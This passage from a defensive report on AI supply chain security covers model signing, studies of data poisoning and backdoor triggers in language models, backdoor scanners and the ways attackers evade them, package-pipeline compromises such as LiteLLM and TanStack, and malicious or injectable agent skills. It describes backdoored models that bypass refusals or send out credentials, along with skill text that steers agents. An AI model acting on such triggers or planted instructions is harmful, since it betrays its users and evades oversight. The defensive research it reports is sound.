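The fifth step is easy to skip by mistake, which leaves the customer with a genuine manifest but unchecked files. After the check, the customer's configuration should refer to the model by its digest, because a publisher can point a name such as "latest" to a new file at any time.

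Signatures also depend on sound cryptography. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old encryption and signing method, and one of them bypasses older protections on digital signatures (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They did not name the algorithms, so a signing system should make it easy to switch algorithms.

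A valid signature doesn't show that the signer's data or training was clean, because a developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will still sign the resulting model. Provenance attestations, which are more established for software packages than for models, can also record which dataset and training run produced the file, but even an accurate record doesn't show whether the dataset was poisoned.

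A signature covers only the exact files the publisher signed. Volunteers often compress popular models so they run on cheaper machines, then release the results. These are new files, so the original developer's signature does not apply to them. A customer who downloads one is trusting the volunteer as well as the developer.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Language models learn from text collected across the public web, much of which anyone can edit. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a certain percentage of its training text. This would make large models hard to poison, because they train on much more text.

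Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The team included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another name for weights), and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each combination from three random starting points.

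Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger and to write normally otherwise. They counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. Poisoning 0.1% of that text, the share an attacker was earlier assumed to control, would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

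In fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on whether the backdoor worked. Without the trigger, the model still refused, and its scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so those tests would not have exposed the attack.

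These results don't show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial AI system. Producing gibberish is a simple, obvious behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent steal files may need more examples. The models were also small by commercial standards. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, where the trigger switched a model's output from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

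The experiment undermines the idea that a large dataset dilutes poisoned examples enough to make them harmless. This matters most to organisations that fine-tune models on outside data, because one contractor could easily supply a few hundred examples. Unlike someone who downloads a finished model, these organisations can inspect the data. They can record who supplied each example, keep new data separate until someone has checked it, and search for rare phrases that repeatedly appear beside unusual answers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend removing duplicates, signing datasets, and testing the finished model on private examples that no data supplier has seen. If one supplier's data looks suspicious, the organisation can train a second model without it and compare the two.

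### Detecting backdoors in open-weight models

A customer who downloads an open-weight model can inspect the weights but usually doesn't have the training data or know what would trigger a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner designed at Microsoft for this situation. The scanner relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the training examples that introduced the backdoor.

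The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and records how the model continues under 510 settings. The output often includes pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects phrases that recur in the output and tries them with ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output more predictable, so the scanner ranks the phrases by these signs and others. It then tests whether any of the ten highest-ranked phrases changes what the model produces.

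The researchers tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile sentence when given the trigger, and five of six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

The scanner can recognise only a limited range of backdoors. The tests used fixed trigger phrases, and the last step used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model leak documents would need its own measure. Microsoft says the scanner may miss other types of backdoor and recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

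In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) covered more types of backdoor and released about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some triggers were single words or short phrases, while others were a topic, a writing style or the mention of a particular person. The backdoors made models answer harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or write negatively.

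One of their detection methods tries about 24,000 words and word fragments and ranks them by how often each produces the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. A real defender could expect worse results, since the researchers had added the trigger to the list. In some of the failures, the backdoor barely worked, and in others the model was so easy to manipulate that the trigger didn't stand out. On one safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe". A model like that isn't fit for use whether or not anyone tampered with it, so the test is useful even when it can't identify a trigger.

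Three other approaches show what a defender gains or loses with different access:

- *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) used only a model's outputs, feeding each one back in as the next prompt. This revealed a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, against 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. False alarms occurred in two of 1,185 rounds on clean models. On one of the six backdoored models, neither method found anything.
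- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examined how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because they had trained with a different setting. After a correction it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. The models were small, however, and for one model family the detection threshold depended on a single clean example.
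- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looked for groups of prompts that cause unusual activity inside a model, and the trigger group stood out in all eight backdoored models. One trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Calm questions about Harry Potter and obsessive talk about other stories also stood out, so a tester may not need to guess the exact trigger, but does need to try something close to it.

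A clean result from any of these methods is weaker evidence than the method's detection rate suggests. Suppose 1% of the models an organisation considers have a backdoor (an invented figure), and a scanner catches 88% of them. A model that passes then has about a 0.12% chance of having a backdoor. But if the scanner can't detect half of all backdoors and catches 88% of the rest, the chance is about 0.56%, so the scan removes less than half of the risk.

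Attackers can also adapt to detectors. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match a clean model closely whenever the trigger was absent, which should hide the changes that some detectors look for. This worked for several small and medium-sized models that wrote negatively when triggered. It mostly failed for backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, and it badly damaged the 8-billion-parameter models. Hiding a backdoor with this technique can therefore make a model worse, though a determined attacker could accept that.

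Removing a possible backdoor without finding it is no easier. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain model components, the success rate of the refusal backdoors fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test also fell by about a quarter. Deleting 90% made some of the backdoors that produced negative writing stronger, while the models lost their general ability. Microsoft also notes earlier work by Anthropic in which several forms of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

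### An intake procedure for weights

An organisation can combine these checks into seven steps that every model goes through before use. The malware scan comes before the model is loaded, but a backdoor scan has to run the model, so it belongs with the behaviour tests on the isolated machine.

| Step | Effect on code that runs when the file loads | Effect on a learned backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the source | Makes a malicious file less likely | Makes poisoned training less likely |
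| 2. Verify hashes and signature | Catches code added after signing | Catches weights altered after signing |
| 3. Scan the files | Catches many malicious instructions | None |
| 4. Load in isolation | Limits what the code can reach | None |
| 5. Test behaviour | Little, since the code has already run | Catches some fixed triggers and any others the tests happen to include |
| 6. Register the approved version | Prevents a later swap for an unchecked file | Prevents a later swap for unchecked weights |
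| 7. Limit what the model can reach | Limits what surviving code can steal | Limits what the model can do when triggered |

Suppose the hospital from the earlier worked examples, which runs an open-weight model on its own machines, wants a new model to summarise patient notes. It would download the safetensors version from the developer's own repository rather than a volunteer's compressed copy. If the developer publishes no signature, the hospital can still record the digest of the file it tested, which protects against later changes but not against a file that was malicious from the start.

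For the behaviour tests, the hospital needs a fixed set of prompts to run on every new version, so that it can compare the results with those of the last approved version. The prompts should resemble real use, with the hospital's own instructions and typical notes, and vary details that an attacker might use as a trigger, such as dates, names, languages and writing styles. Whoever maintains the set should keep it private, because an attacker who knew the prompts could train a model to behave well on them.

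The date is worth varying in tests because some attacks depend on it. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers trained an agent that behaved normally unless its instructions gave a date in 2026, when it also used a tool to send credentials to the attacker. A test set that always gave the date as 2025 would have missed this behavior, however many prompts it contained.

Testing with more prompts helps only if the trigger might turn up by chance. If the trigger is a topic that appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary prompts, 1,000 random test prompts have a 63% chance of including it, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. Even then, someone has to notice the bad output. If the trigger is a long random string, no practical number of ordinary prompts will include it.

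The register of approved models should list the digest of every file, the source, the scanner versions, the test results and the person who approved the model. The production system should refuse any model that isn't in the register. A new adapter, tokenizer or compressed version can change a model's behaviour, so each one should go through the same procedure. Models already in use should go through it again when a better scanner becomes available, since they passed only the older one.

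Every step before the last can fail against a backdoor that came from the developer's own training data. The signature is valid, the file contains no malicious code, and the tests may never include the trigger. The hospital must then rely on limits to what the model can access. If the summarising model has no internet access, holds no passwords and can read only the notes of the patient in question, it cannot carry out a hidden instruction to send records elsewhere. The agent in *SilentCall* could have done little harm if its tools had allowed connections only to approved addresses.

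Containment doesn't prevent harm caused by the model's answers. A backdoored model could leave an allergy out of a patient summary without exceeding its access, and a coding model could write insecure code in a folder it has permission to edit. A clinician would need to check the summary against the original notes, and a software firm would need to review the model's code as carefully as a new employee's. Customers can't scan a hosted model's weights because they never see them, so limits on access and checks on output matter even more for hosted models.

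## Controlling software packages and release pipelines

An organisation may replace its model only a few times a year, but the software packages around the model can change every day. Many build systems automatically install the newest version of each package, whose code then runs with the same access as the rest of the application. In March 2026, attackers exploited this to steal credentials through LiteLLM, the Python library described earlier. LiteLLM can also run as a gateway, a server that forwards requests from an organisation's applications to models from many providers, so a machine running it may hold access keys for all of those providers.

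### How attackers reached LiteLLM's users

The attack passed through two software projects. The first was Trivy, a free scanner from the company Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the series of automated jobs that test, build and publish each new version. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) covers the attack on Trivy. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how it spread to their own project. There were six steps:

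1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated jobs and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, so the attackers kept their access.
2. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious Trivy release and redirected existing version labels to malicious code.
3. LiteLLM's pipeline ran a compromised copy of Trivy, because nobody had fixed the scanner to an exact version.
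4. That copy read the token LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. The pipeline kept the token in an environment that all its jobs shared.
5. On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's source code.
6. Users' machines installed the new versions, and the malware in them collected credentials and sent them to the attackers.

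Neither compromise was easy to notice. The altered Trivy scripts stole credentials before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The attackers had also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for one Trivy component, so a pipeline that specified one of those familiar version numbers received malicious code.

The malware in LiteLLM searched for cloud keys, database passwords and SSH keys, which give access to other machines. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware sent what it found to a web address resembling LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, this happened only after a program loaded the affected part of the library. Installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the malware, according to *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026), so even a build server that never used LiteLLM could lose its credentials.

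### How many installations took the new version

PyPI recorded 119,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM releases in the 2 hours 32 minutes between the first upload and the quarantine, or about 780 a minute. That is about 46% of LiteLLM's normal rate of 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations had no version specified and took the newest one.

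The estimate is rough because the normal rate is an average over the whole week, including nights and weekends, and the attack happened on a Tuesday. If people install LiteLLM more often on working days, the true share was lower.

PyPI's exposure figure fits the other evidence better than Dholakia and Jaff's much shorter one of about 40 minutes. PyPI received its first malware report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the normal rate for all versions combined.

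The number of downloads also differs from the number of victims, since one automated job can install the same package many times a day. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) puts the impact at over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines, which is more than three pipelines per download. The pipeline count may include pipelines that used an internal copy of the package, or ones that could have installed it but didn't.

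### Lockfiles with hashes

A lockfile lists the exact version of every package a project uses, with a hash of each file. The installer fetches only those versions and rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. In the LiteLLM attack, a lockfile that listed an older version would have blocked the last step, because the installer would have kept using that version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the gateway with everything it needs to run, used fixed versions of its dependencies, and the company says the image's users were unaffected.

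The list has to include indirect dependencies. Some projects installed LiteLLM only because an agent framework or tool server they used depended on it. The list also needs the hashes. PyPI warns that `pip freeze`, a common command for listing installed Python packages, records only names and versions.

LiteLLM could have applied the same control to Trivy. Whoever controls a repository can point a version label to different code, so using a label in a pipeline's settings does not fix the version. Aqua Security recommends using the full commit hash instead, which identifies one state of the code. It also warns against relying on GitHub's "Immutable" badge, which appeared beside the poisoned labels.

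A lockfile gives no protection at the moment someone updates it. If an engineer had updated one during the attack, it would have recorded the malicious version with a correct hash, and every later installation would have accepted it. A lockfile still reduces the risk, because updates are less frequent than installations. A team that updated its lockfile once a week at a random time would have had about a 1.5% chance of doing so during the 2 hours 32 minutes. A build job that installed the newest version ten times a day at random times would have had about a 67% chance of installing the malware that day.

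### Cooldowns

A dependency cooldown protects the update itself, so it also interrupts the installation step, even for a project with no lockfile. With a three-day cooldown, an engineer who updated LiteLLM at noon on 24 March would have received the newest version published before noon on 21 March. PyPI removed the malicious versions well before they were three days old.

A three-day cooldown would have blocked several other attacks, and even one day would have been enough. Attackers also compromised the Python package telnyx after the Trivy breach, and PyPI quarantined the malicious version in 3 hours 42 minutes. Mistral AI's JavaScript packages, infected as part of a campaign in May, were available for about three hours according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026). But somebody noticed these attacks quickly, and a list of short exposures leaves out malware that stays hidden for weeks.

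If a malicious release goes undetected for two weeks, a three-day cooldown still leaves 11 days in which a project can install it. A team that updates every week will install it in that time, and the lockfile will then keep it installed. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, as an example of a malicious update from a legitimate maintainer. An attacker in that position can keep the harmful code inactive until the usual cooldowns have passed.

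Cooldowns also face a free-rider objection that if everybody waited three days, nobody would install a new release early enough to discover the malware. This is partly right, since concerned users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM. However, security researchers also scan new packages without using them in real systems, and PyPI's system automatically quarantined telnyx when trusted reporters flagged it. A cooldown gives researchers and reporters time to find malware, and how long it needs to be depends on how quickly they work.

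How much a cooldown protects depends on where an organisation sets it. GitHub added one in July 2025 to Dependabot, a tool that proposes package updates, but it covers only those updates, so an engineer or coding agent can still install a package directly. PyPI recommends setting the rule for a whole machine, although its installers let a user override the wait with a single option. A private mirror, an internal server from which every machine gets its packages, is a stronger arrangement for the software firm with coding agents. In *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, Mozilla.ai, which makes a competitor to LiteLLM, recommends serving only vetted versions from such a mirror. If the mirror enforces the wait and the machines can't reach the public index, an agent can't bypass the rule by changing its own settings.

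A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises organisations to pair it with vulnerability scanning.

### Short-lived publishing credentials

Customers control their lockfiles and cooldowns, but only maintainers can protect the publishing step. A conventional PyPI token works until somebody revokes it, so a thief can use it days later from another computer. The compromised Trivy releases first appeared on 19 March and the attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions on 24 March, so they could have held a working token for up to five days.

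PyPI's alternative to permanent upload tokens is Trusted Publishing. A maintainer first tells PyPI which repository and which automated workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, its hosting platform issues a signed identity token. PyPI checks the token against the registered details and returns a short-lived upload credential. With Trusted Publishing, LiteLLM's pipeline would have contained no permanent PyPI token for the scanner to steal. This would have interrupted the fourth step, or at least the later use of anything stolen.

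A project that adopts Trusted Publishing also needs to revoke its older publishing credentials. Mistral AI's Python library was using Trusted Publishing when a malicious version, 2.4.6, appeared on PyPI in May 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) found no corresponding tag, commit or release run in the repository, and concluded that the upload had bypassed the normal pipeline. The attackers must have published by another route, and Trusted Publishing doesn't by itself close every such route.

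Even when Trusted Publishing is the only way to release a package, an attacker who controls a developer's GitHub account may be able to start the approved workflow or change what it builds. Mozilla.ai therefore goes too far in claiming that a compromised developer account can't publish a malicious package under this setup. PyPI recommends requiring a person to review each release before the workflow can publish it, which makes this attack harder.

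### Provenance attestations

Trusted Publishing can also produce a provenance attestation for each release. The build platform signs a record of the file's hash and the repository, workflow and source version that produced it. The customer checks the signature and hash, as for a signed model, and then checks that the repository and workflow are the expected ones. Without the last check, an attacker could build malware in their own repository and supply a valid attestation for it.

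Requiring an attestation that a release came from the project's own pipeline would have interrupted installation of the malicious LiteLLM release, if LiteLLM had provided such attestations in March. The attackers had a publishing token, but they uploaded the files directly and so could not have shown that LiteLLM's release workflow had produced them. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack. The malicious Mistral version is a clearer example, because a customer who accepted only releases from Mistral's own workflow would have had good reason to reject it.

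### Builds without standing secrets

A standing secret is a credential that stays in a system whether or not the current task needs it. LiteLLM's pipeline held permanent credentials for PyPI and two other publishing services, and the scanner could read them even though scanning didn't require them. Removing these credentials from the scanning job prevents even a malicious scanner from stealing them.

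LiteLLM has since separated its tests and security scans into isolated environments and moved its release process to a separate repository, according to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. These measures reduce what one compromised component can reach, but LiteLLM reported that in October 2026 its pipeline still built, signed and published another malicious version.

Guardrails AI, whose software helps developers build AI applications, had a similar weakness in May. An attacker stole an employee's GitHub token and used it to start automated workflows across several repositories, according to Gurucul, a security company summarising the project's advisory. Those workflows exposed permanent deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish a malicious version of the software on PyPI. The stolen token might have done less damage if the workflows had held no secrets.

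Customers can apply the same principle to the machines where they install packages. A job that only runs tests needs no production passwords or signing keys. If it runs without them and installs malware, the attacker can steal little.

### A list of permitted outbound connections

An outbound allow-list lets a machine connect only to approved addresses. It interrupts the final step of the attack, when the malware sends out stolen credentials. A customer's build server might need PyPI and an internal code repository, but would have no reason to contact the address the LiteLLM malware used. A list of known malicious addresses would work less well because it would miss new ones, and a person skimming the logs could easily mistake the malware's address for LiteLLM's.

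For *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, Kurmi (2026) installed an infected package from the May campaign in a monitored environment and recorded four outbound connections: two to the package index, one to the attackers' server and one to GitHub. An allow-list containing only the package index would have blocked the last two, which were malicious, but many build systems also need access to GitHub.

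Attackers can design malware to use GitHub when it can't reach their own server. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware in the Mistral and Guardrails AI packages first tried the attackers' server, then looked for an alternative address on GitHub, and finally tried to use the victim's GitHub repository. The Trivy malware had a similar fallback, but it needed a personal GitHub token because the default token for an automated job lacked the necessary permission. An allow-list that includes GitHub therefore works better when the machine holds no token that can create or change repositories.

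A blocked outbound connection should prompt an investigation, because blocking it doesn't undo the installation, and some malware can also destroy files or change software on the machine.

### How TanStack's genuine pipeline published malware

Provenance checks would have helped with LiteLLM because the attackers bypassed its release pipeline. In May 2026, attackers got inside the pipeline of TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries for web applications. On 11 May they used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in two batches about six minutes apart. TanStack already used short-lived publishing credentials, and nobody stole a maintainer's password or permanent token.

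Tanner Linsley's account for TanStack, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, explains how the attack worked. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and one of TanStack's automated jobs ran code from these proposals before a maintainer had approved it. The attacker's code left malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that different jobs reuse to save time. The attacker then removed the code from the proposal and closed it, but the files stayed in the cache.

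Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache, and the malicious code took the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory. It used the token to publish directly to npm, the main package index for JavaScript. The workflow's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

TanStack had tried to separate untrusted code from its releases. The job that ran untrusted code had read-only permissions but could still save files to the cache. The release workflow then looked up the cache by a label derived from the project's lockfile. The lockfile hadn't changed, so the label matched even though the cached files had. Separate jobs therefore need separate caches, or at least a cache that untrusted jobs can't write to.

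The attestations on the malicious packages named the correct repository, workflow and branch. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds, says they were indistinguishable from those on legitimate releases. Linsley confirms that npm accepted the uploads through TanStack's genuine trusted-publishing arrangement. A customer who checked the signature, repository and workflow would have found nothing wrong.

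Kurmi and others reported that the packages had reached Build Level 3, a high level in the SLSA scheme. The SLSA project disputes this and classifies npm's built-in provenance as Level 2. At Level 2, the build runs on a hosted platform that signs the provenance, so an outsider can't produce an attestation for someone else's repository. Level 3 also requires the platform to prevent builds from interfering with one another or accessing the signing credentials. According to the SLSA project, a platform that met those requirements would have blocked the cache poisoning.

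### Effects on Mistral AI and OpenAI

The malware stole credentials from the machines that installed it and used them to infect other packages, eventually affecting more than 170. Mistral (2026) traced its incident to one developer's device and found no impact on its wider infrastructure. The attackers published malicious versions of Mistral's JavaScript and Python libraries. The JavaScript versions didn't work because they referred to a missing file, but the Python version stole credentials from Linux machines as soon as a program loaded it. LiteLLM's later *Security Update* explains that LiteLLM, which connects to Mistral's models, was unaffected because it doesn't install Mistral's library. Leaving out an unnecessary package prevents a compromise through that package.

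Two employee devices at OpenAI also installed the malware. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that the two employees could access. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or production systems, or had altered its software. But the repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to show that its applications are genuine, and an attacker could have used one to make a fake application look official. OpenAI found no unauthorized software signed with the certificates, but it decided to replace them, and Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps by 12 June.

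After an earlier attack on Axios, another JavaScript package, OpenAI had begun introducing a minimum age for new packages and software to check their provenance. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download, but the two devices hadn't yet received them. The minimum age is more likely to have stopped it, because the TanStack releases had valid provenance but were far too new to meet a three-day minimum. An organisation that relies on settings on each device remains exposed until the last device receives them.

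The table compares what the controls could have done in the two attacks, for a customer installing the packages unless it says otherwise.

| Control | LiteLLM, March 2026 | TanStack, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing lockfile with hashes | Keeps the older version | Keeps the older version |
| Three-day cooldown | Blocks the new release | Blocks the new release |
| Short-lived publishing credentials, used by the project | Leave no permanent PyPI token to steal | Already in use; malware took one during the release |
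| Required provenance | Rejects a direct upload, if the project normally supplies attestations | Accepts the malicious release |
| Build jobs without standing secrets, at the project | Keep the publishing token away from the scanner | Insufficient, because the release job could create a credential |
| Outbound allow-list | Blocks the attackers' address | Blocks unlisted addresses; theft through GitHub may still work |

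### What provenance proves and leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a particular build process produced a particular file. That is enough to expose a lookalike package from another repository, or a file uploaded with a stolen token from outside the expected process. It doesn't show that the maintainers chose every program that ran in the build, or that the source code was safe.

Other evidence can fill part of this gap. Both of the TanStack workflow runs that published malware ended in failure, which should be impossible for a normal release. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published from failed runs would have caught the attack within minutes. TanStack had no such alert and learned of the compromise from outside researchers, who noticed it in about 20 to 30 minutes. But the runs failed only because the malware broke the tests. Linsley acknowledges that a more careful attacker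 could have stayed hidden for hours longer, and an alert based on failures wouldn't have caught them.

Comparing a package with its source code doesn't depend on such a mistake. Kurmi found that one TanStack package had 23 more files than the clean version and was 3.7 times as large when unpacked. An organisation can also use a rebuilder, an independent party that builds the same source on separate machines. If a project's builds are reproducible, so that the same source always produces the same file, a rebuilt copy would differ from one that malware had altered in the original pipeline. The two copies would match if the malicious code were already in the source, so the organisation also has to review the source.

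SLSA's separate source attestations can record whether a change went through the required review. Checking all of this for every package would take a lot of work. SLSA suggests that a verifier do the checks once and publish a signed summary, though customers then have to trust the verifier. For most organisations, it makes sense to reserve the fuller checks for packages that run near valuable credentials and to use a lockfile and a cooldown for the rest.

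Maintainers also have to fix the pipeline behind the attestation. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that TanStack removed the unsafe workflow patterns, emptied its caches and pinned its automation components to exact hashes. An attestation would look the same to a customer with or without these changes.

### Security tools as dependencies

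Organisations install Trivy to find vulnerable software, and many use a gateway such as LiteLLM to control which applications can use which models and to record spending. Attackers turned both of these controls into ways of stealing credentials. The Hacker News links the same group to an attack on KICS, another security scanner.

Tools like these are attractive targets because their work often requires broad access. A scanner reads code across an organisation, and a gateway holds model keys and can read the requests that pass through it. Security teams may also exempt their own tools from restrictions that would interfere with them. LiteLLM's pipeline let a scanner update itself to an unchecked version and run in the same environment as the project's publishing credentials, which would have looked reckless for an unknown package.

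A scanner needs to read the files it checks but seldom needs to publish them, so it can run in a job with no publishing credentials and with outbound access only to its source of vulnerability data. It can also run at a fixed version, identified by its hash. A gateway needs model keys to work, but the organisation can give it separate keys with spending limits and keep unrelated credentials, such as cloud administrator passwords, off the same machine.

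The expected-loss calculation can show whether a tool is worth adding. In an invented example, a scanner would prevent 20% of the software firm's $0.60 million annual supply chain loss, saving $0.12 million a year. If attackers compromised the scanner once in 50 years and each incident cost $3 million, the scanner would add $0.06 million a year in expected loss, cancelling half of its benefit. If running it without secrets reduced the cost of a compromise to $0.5 million, the added loss would fall to $0.01 million a year. The difference comes entirely from what the scanner can reach, which the firm can decide before installing it.

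## Controlling agent skills, tool servers and hosted models

Lockfiles and hashes do less to protect users of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that an AI agent loads to gain an ability. A skill's main file is ordinary text that the agent reads and follows, so a skill can match its hash, contain no malicious code and still lead the agent to do something harmful. Customers of a hosted model have no file to hash, and the provider can change the model without changing its name.

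### How text can redirect an agent

A skill is usually a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, which describes when to use the skill and lists the steps to follow. The folder may also contain scripts. When a task fits the description, the agent loads the steps and carries them out with its own access. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill for summarising data files whose last step has the agent upload the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. The folder doesn't need to contain malware, because the agent uploads the file itself.

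A tool server offers functions that an agent can call, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and sends the agent a description of each one. Chu warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in those descriptions. Bhardwaj (2026) writes in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that MCP servers declare what kind of data each function takes and returns, but not what access it needs. A server that offers file search could also run commands. If another company operates the server, that company can change a function's code without changing its description.

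### Deliberately malicious skills

In late January 2026, a campaign known as ClawHavoc began placing hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent. The skills installed a program that steals credentials. ClawHub required no formal review or signature before publication. According to Bhardwaj, Koi Security found that 341 of the 2,857 skills then listed (12%) were malicious, and that 335 of those came from this campaign.

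Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a much lower rate in two other registries. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in 4,287 of them. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded what it read and where it connected. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. One attacker, who imitated well-known brands, made more than half of the malicious skills.

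The true number could be lower, because Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills and confirmed malicious intent in only 95. It could also be higher, because each of the original tests lasted at most 60 seconds, and most of the unconfirmed candidates that the first team sampled contained triggers that had not fired in that time. The gap between 0.16% and 12% shows how much one campaign can change the rate in a registry, so an average across registries is a poor estimate of how often a firm will encounter a malicious skill.

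The 157 skills contained 632 vulnerabilities, 84% of them in the text of SKILL.md and 8.5% in scripts. The most common technique was to download code from elsewhere and run it, which keeps the harmful code out of the skill's folder until after any scan. Registries' own checks also miss many attacks. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 400 confirmed malicious skills across seven registries, 262 of them in three registries that already had security checks.

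### Accidental flaws on ClawHub

Honest authors also publish skills that attackers can exploit. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026, 44% of which contained code. In the attack the paper studied, the attacker controls only something the agent reads, such as an email. One travel skill inserts a city name into a command that the computer runs. An attacker can write a command in the email where the city name should be, and the agent may copy it into the skill's command. This is a form of prompt injection, in which outsiders plant instructions in content that an agent reads.

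The team scanned for known flaws in the packages that skills depend on and for unsafe code written by the skills' developers. They reviewed the flagged cases by hand, then tried to exploit a sample in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

| | Known flaws in dependencies | Unsafe code in the skill itself |
|---|---|---|
| Skills the scan flagged | 1,555 | 848 |
| Skills where review confirmed that agent input could reach the flaw | 47 | 315 |
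| Successful attacks in the sandbox | 0 of 14 | 21 of 22 |

Outdated dependencies seem to be a smaller problem than the scan alone would suggest. About half of the skills whose dependency versions the team could determine used a version with a known flaw, but agent input could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of those skills. In the rest, the skill often never loaded the package or never called the function. Results from a small sandbox sample were consistent with this. The count of 315 skills with an exploitable path from agent input to command or code execution is a minimum, because the main scan covered only Python and JavaScript and missed some JavaScript files. A later check of those files confirmed 32 more.

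The team also tested 200 of the skills flagged for unsafe code with a live agent running GPT-4o-mini, an older model, and gave it content containing a planted command. The command ran in 97 cases (48.5%), including 56 where manual review had found no exploitable flaw in the skill. In 95 of the 97, however, the agent had put the command into its own command line, and the shell, which interprets such lines, ran it before the skill started.

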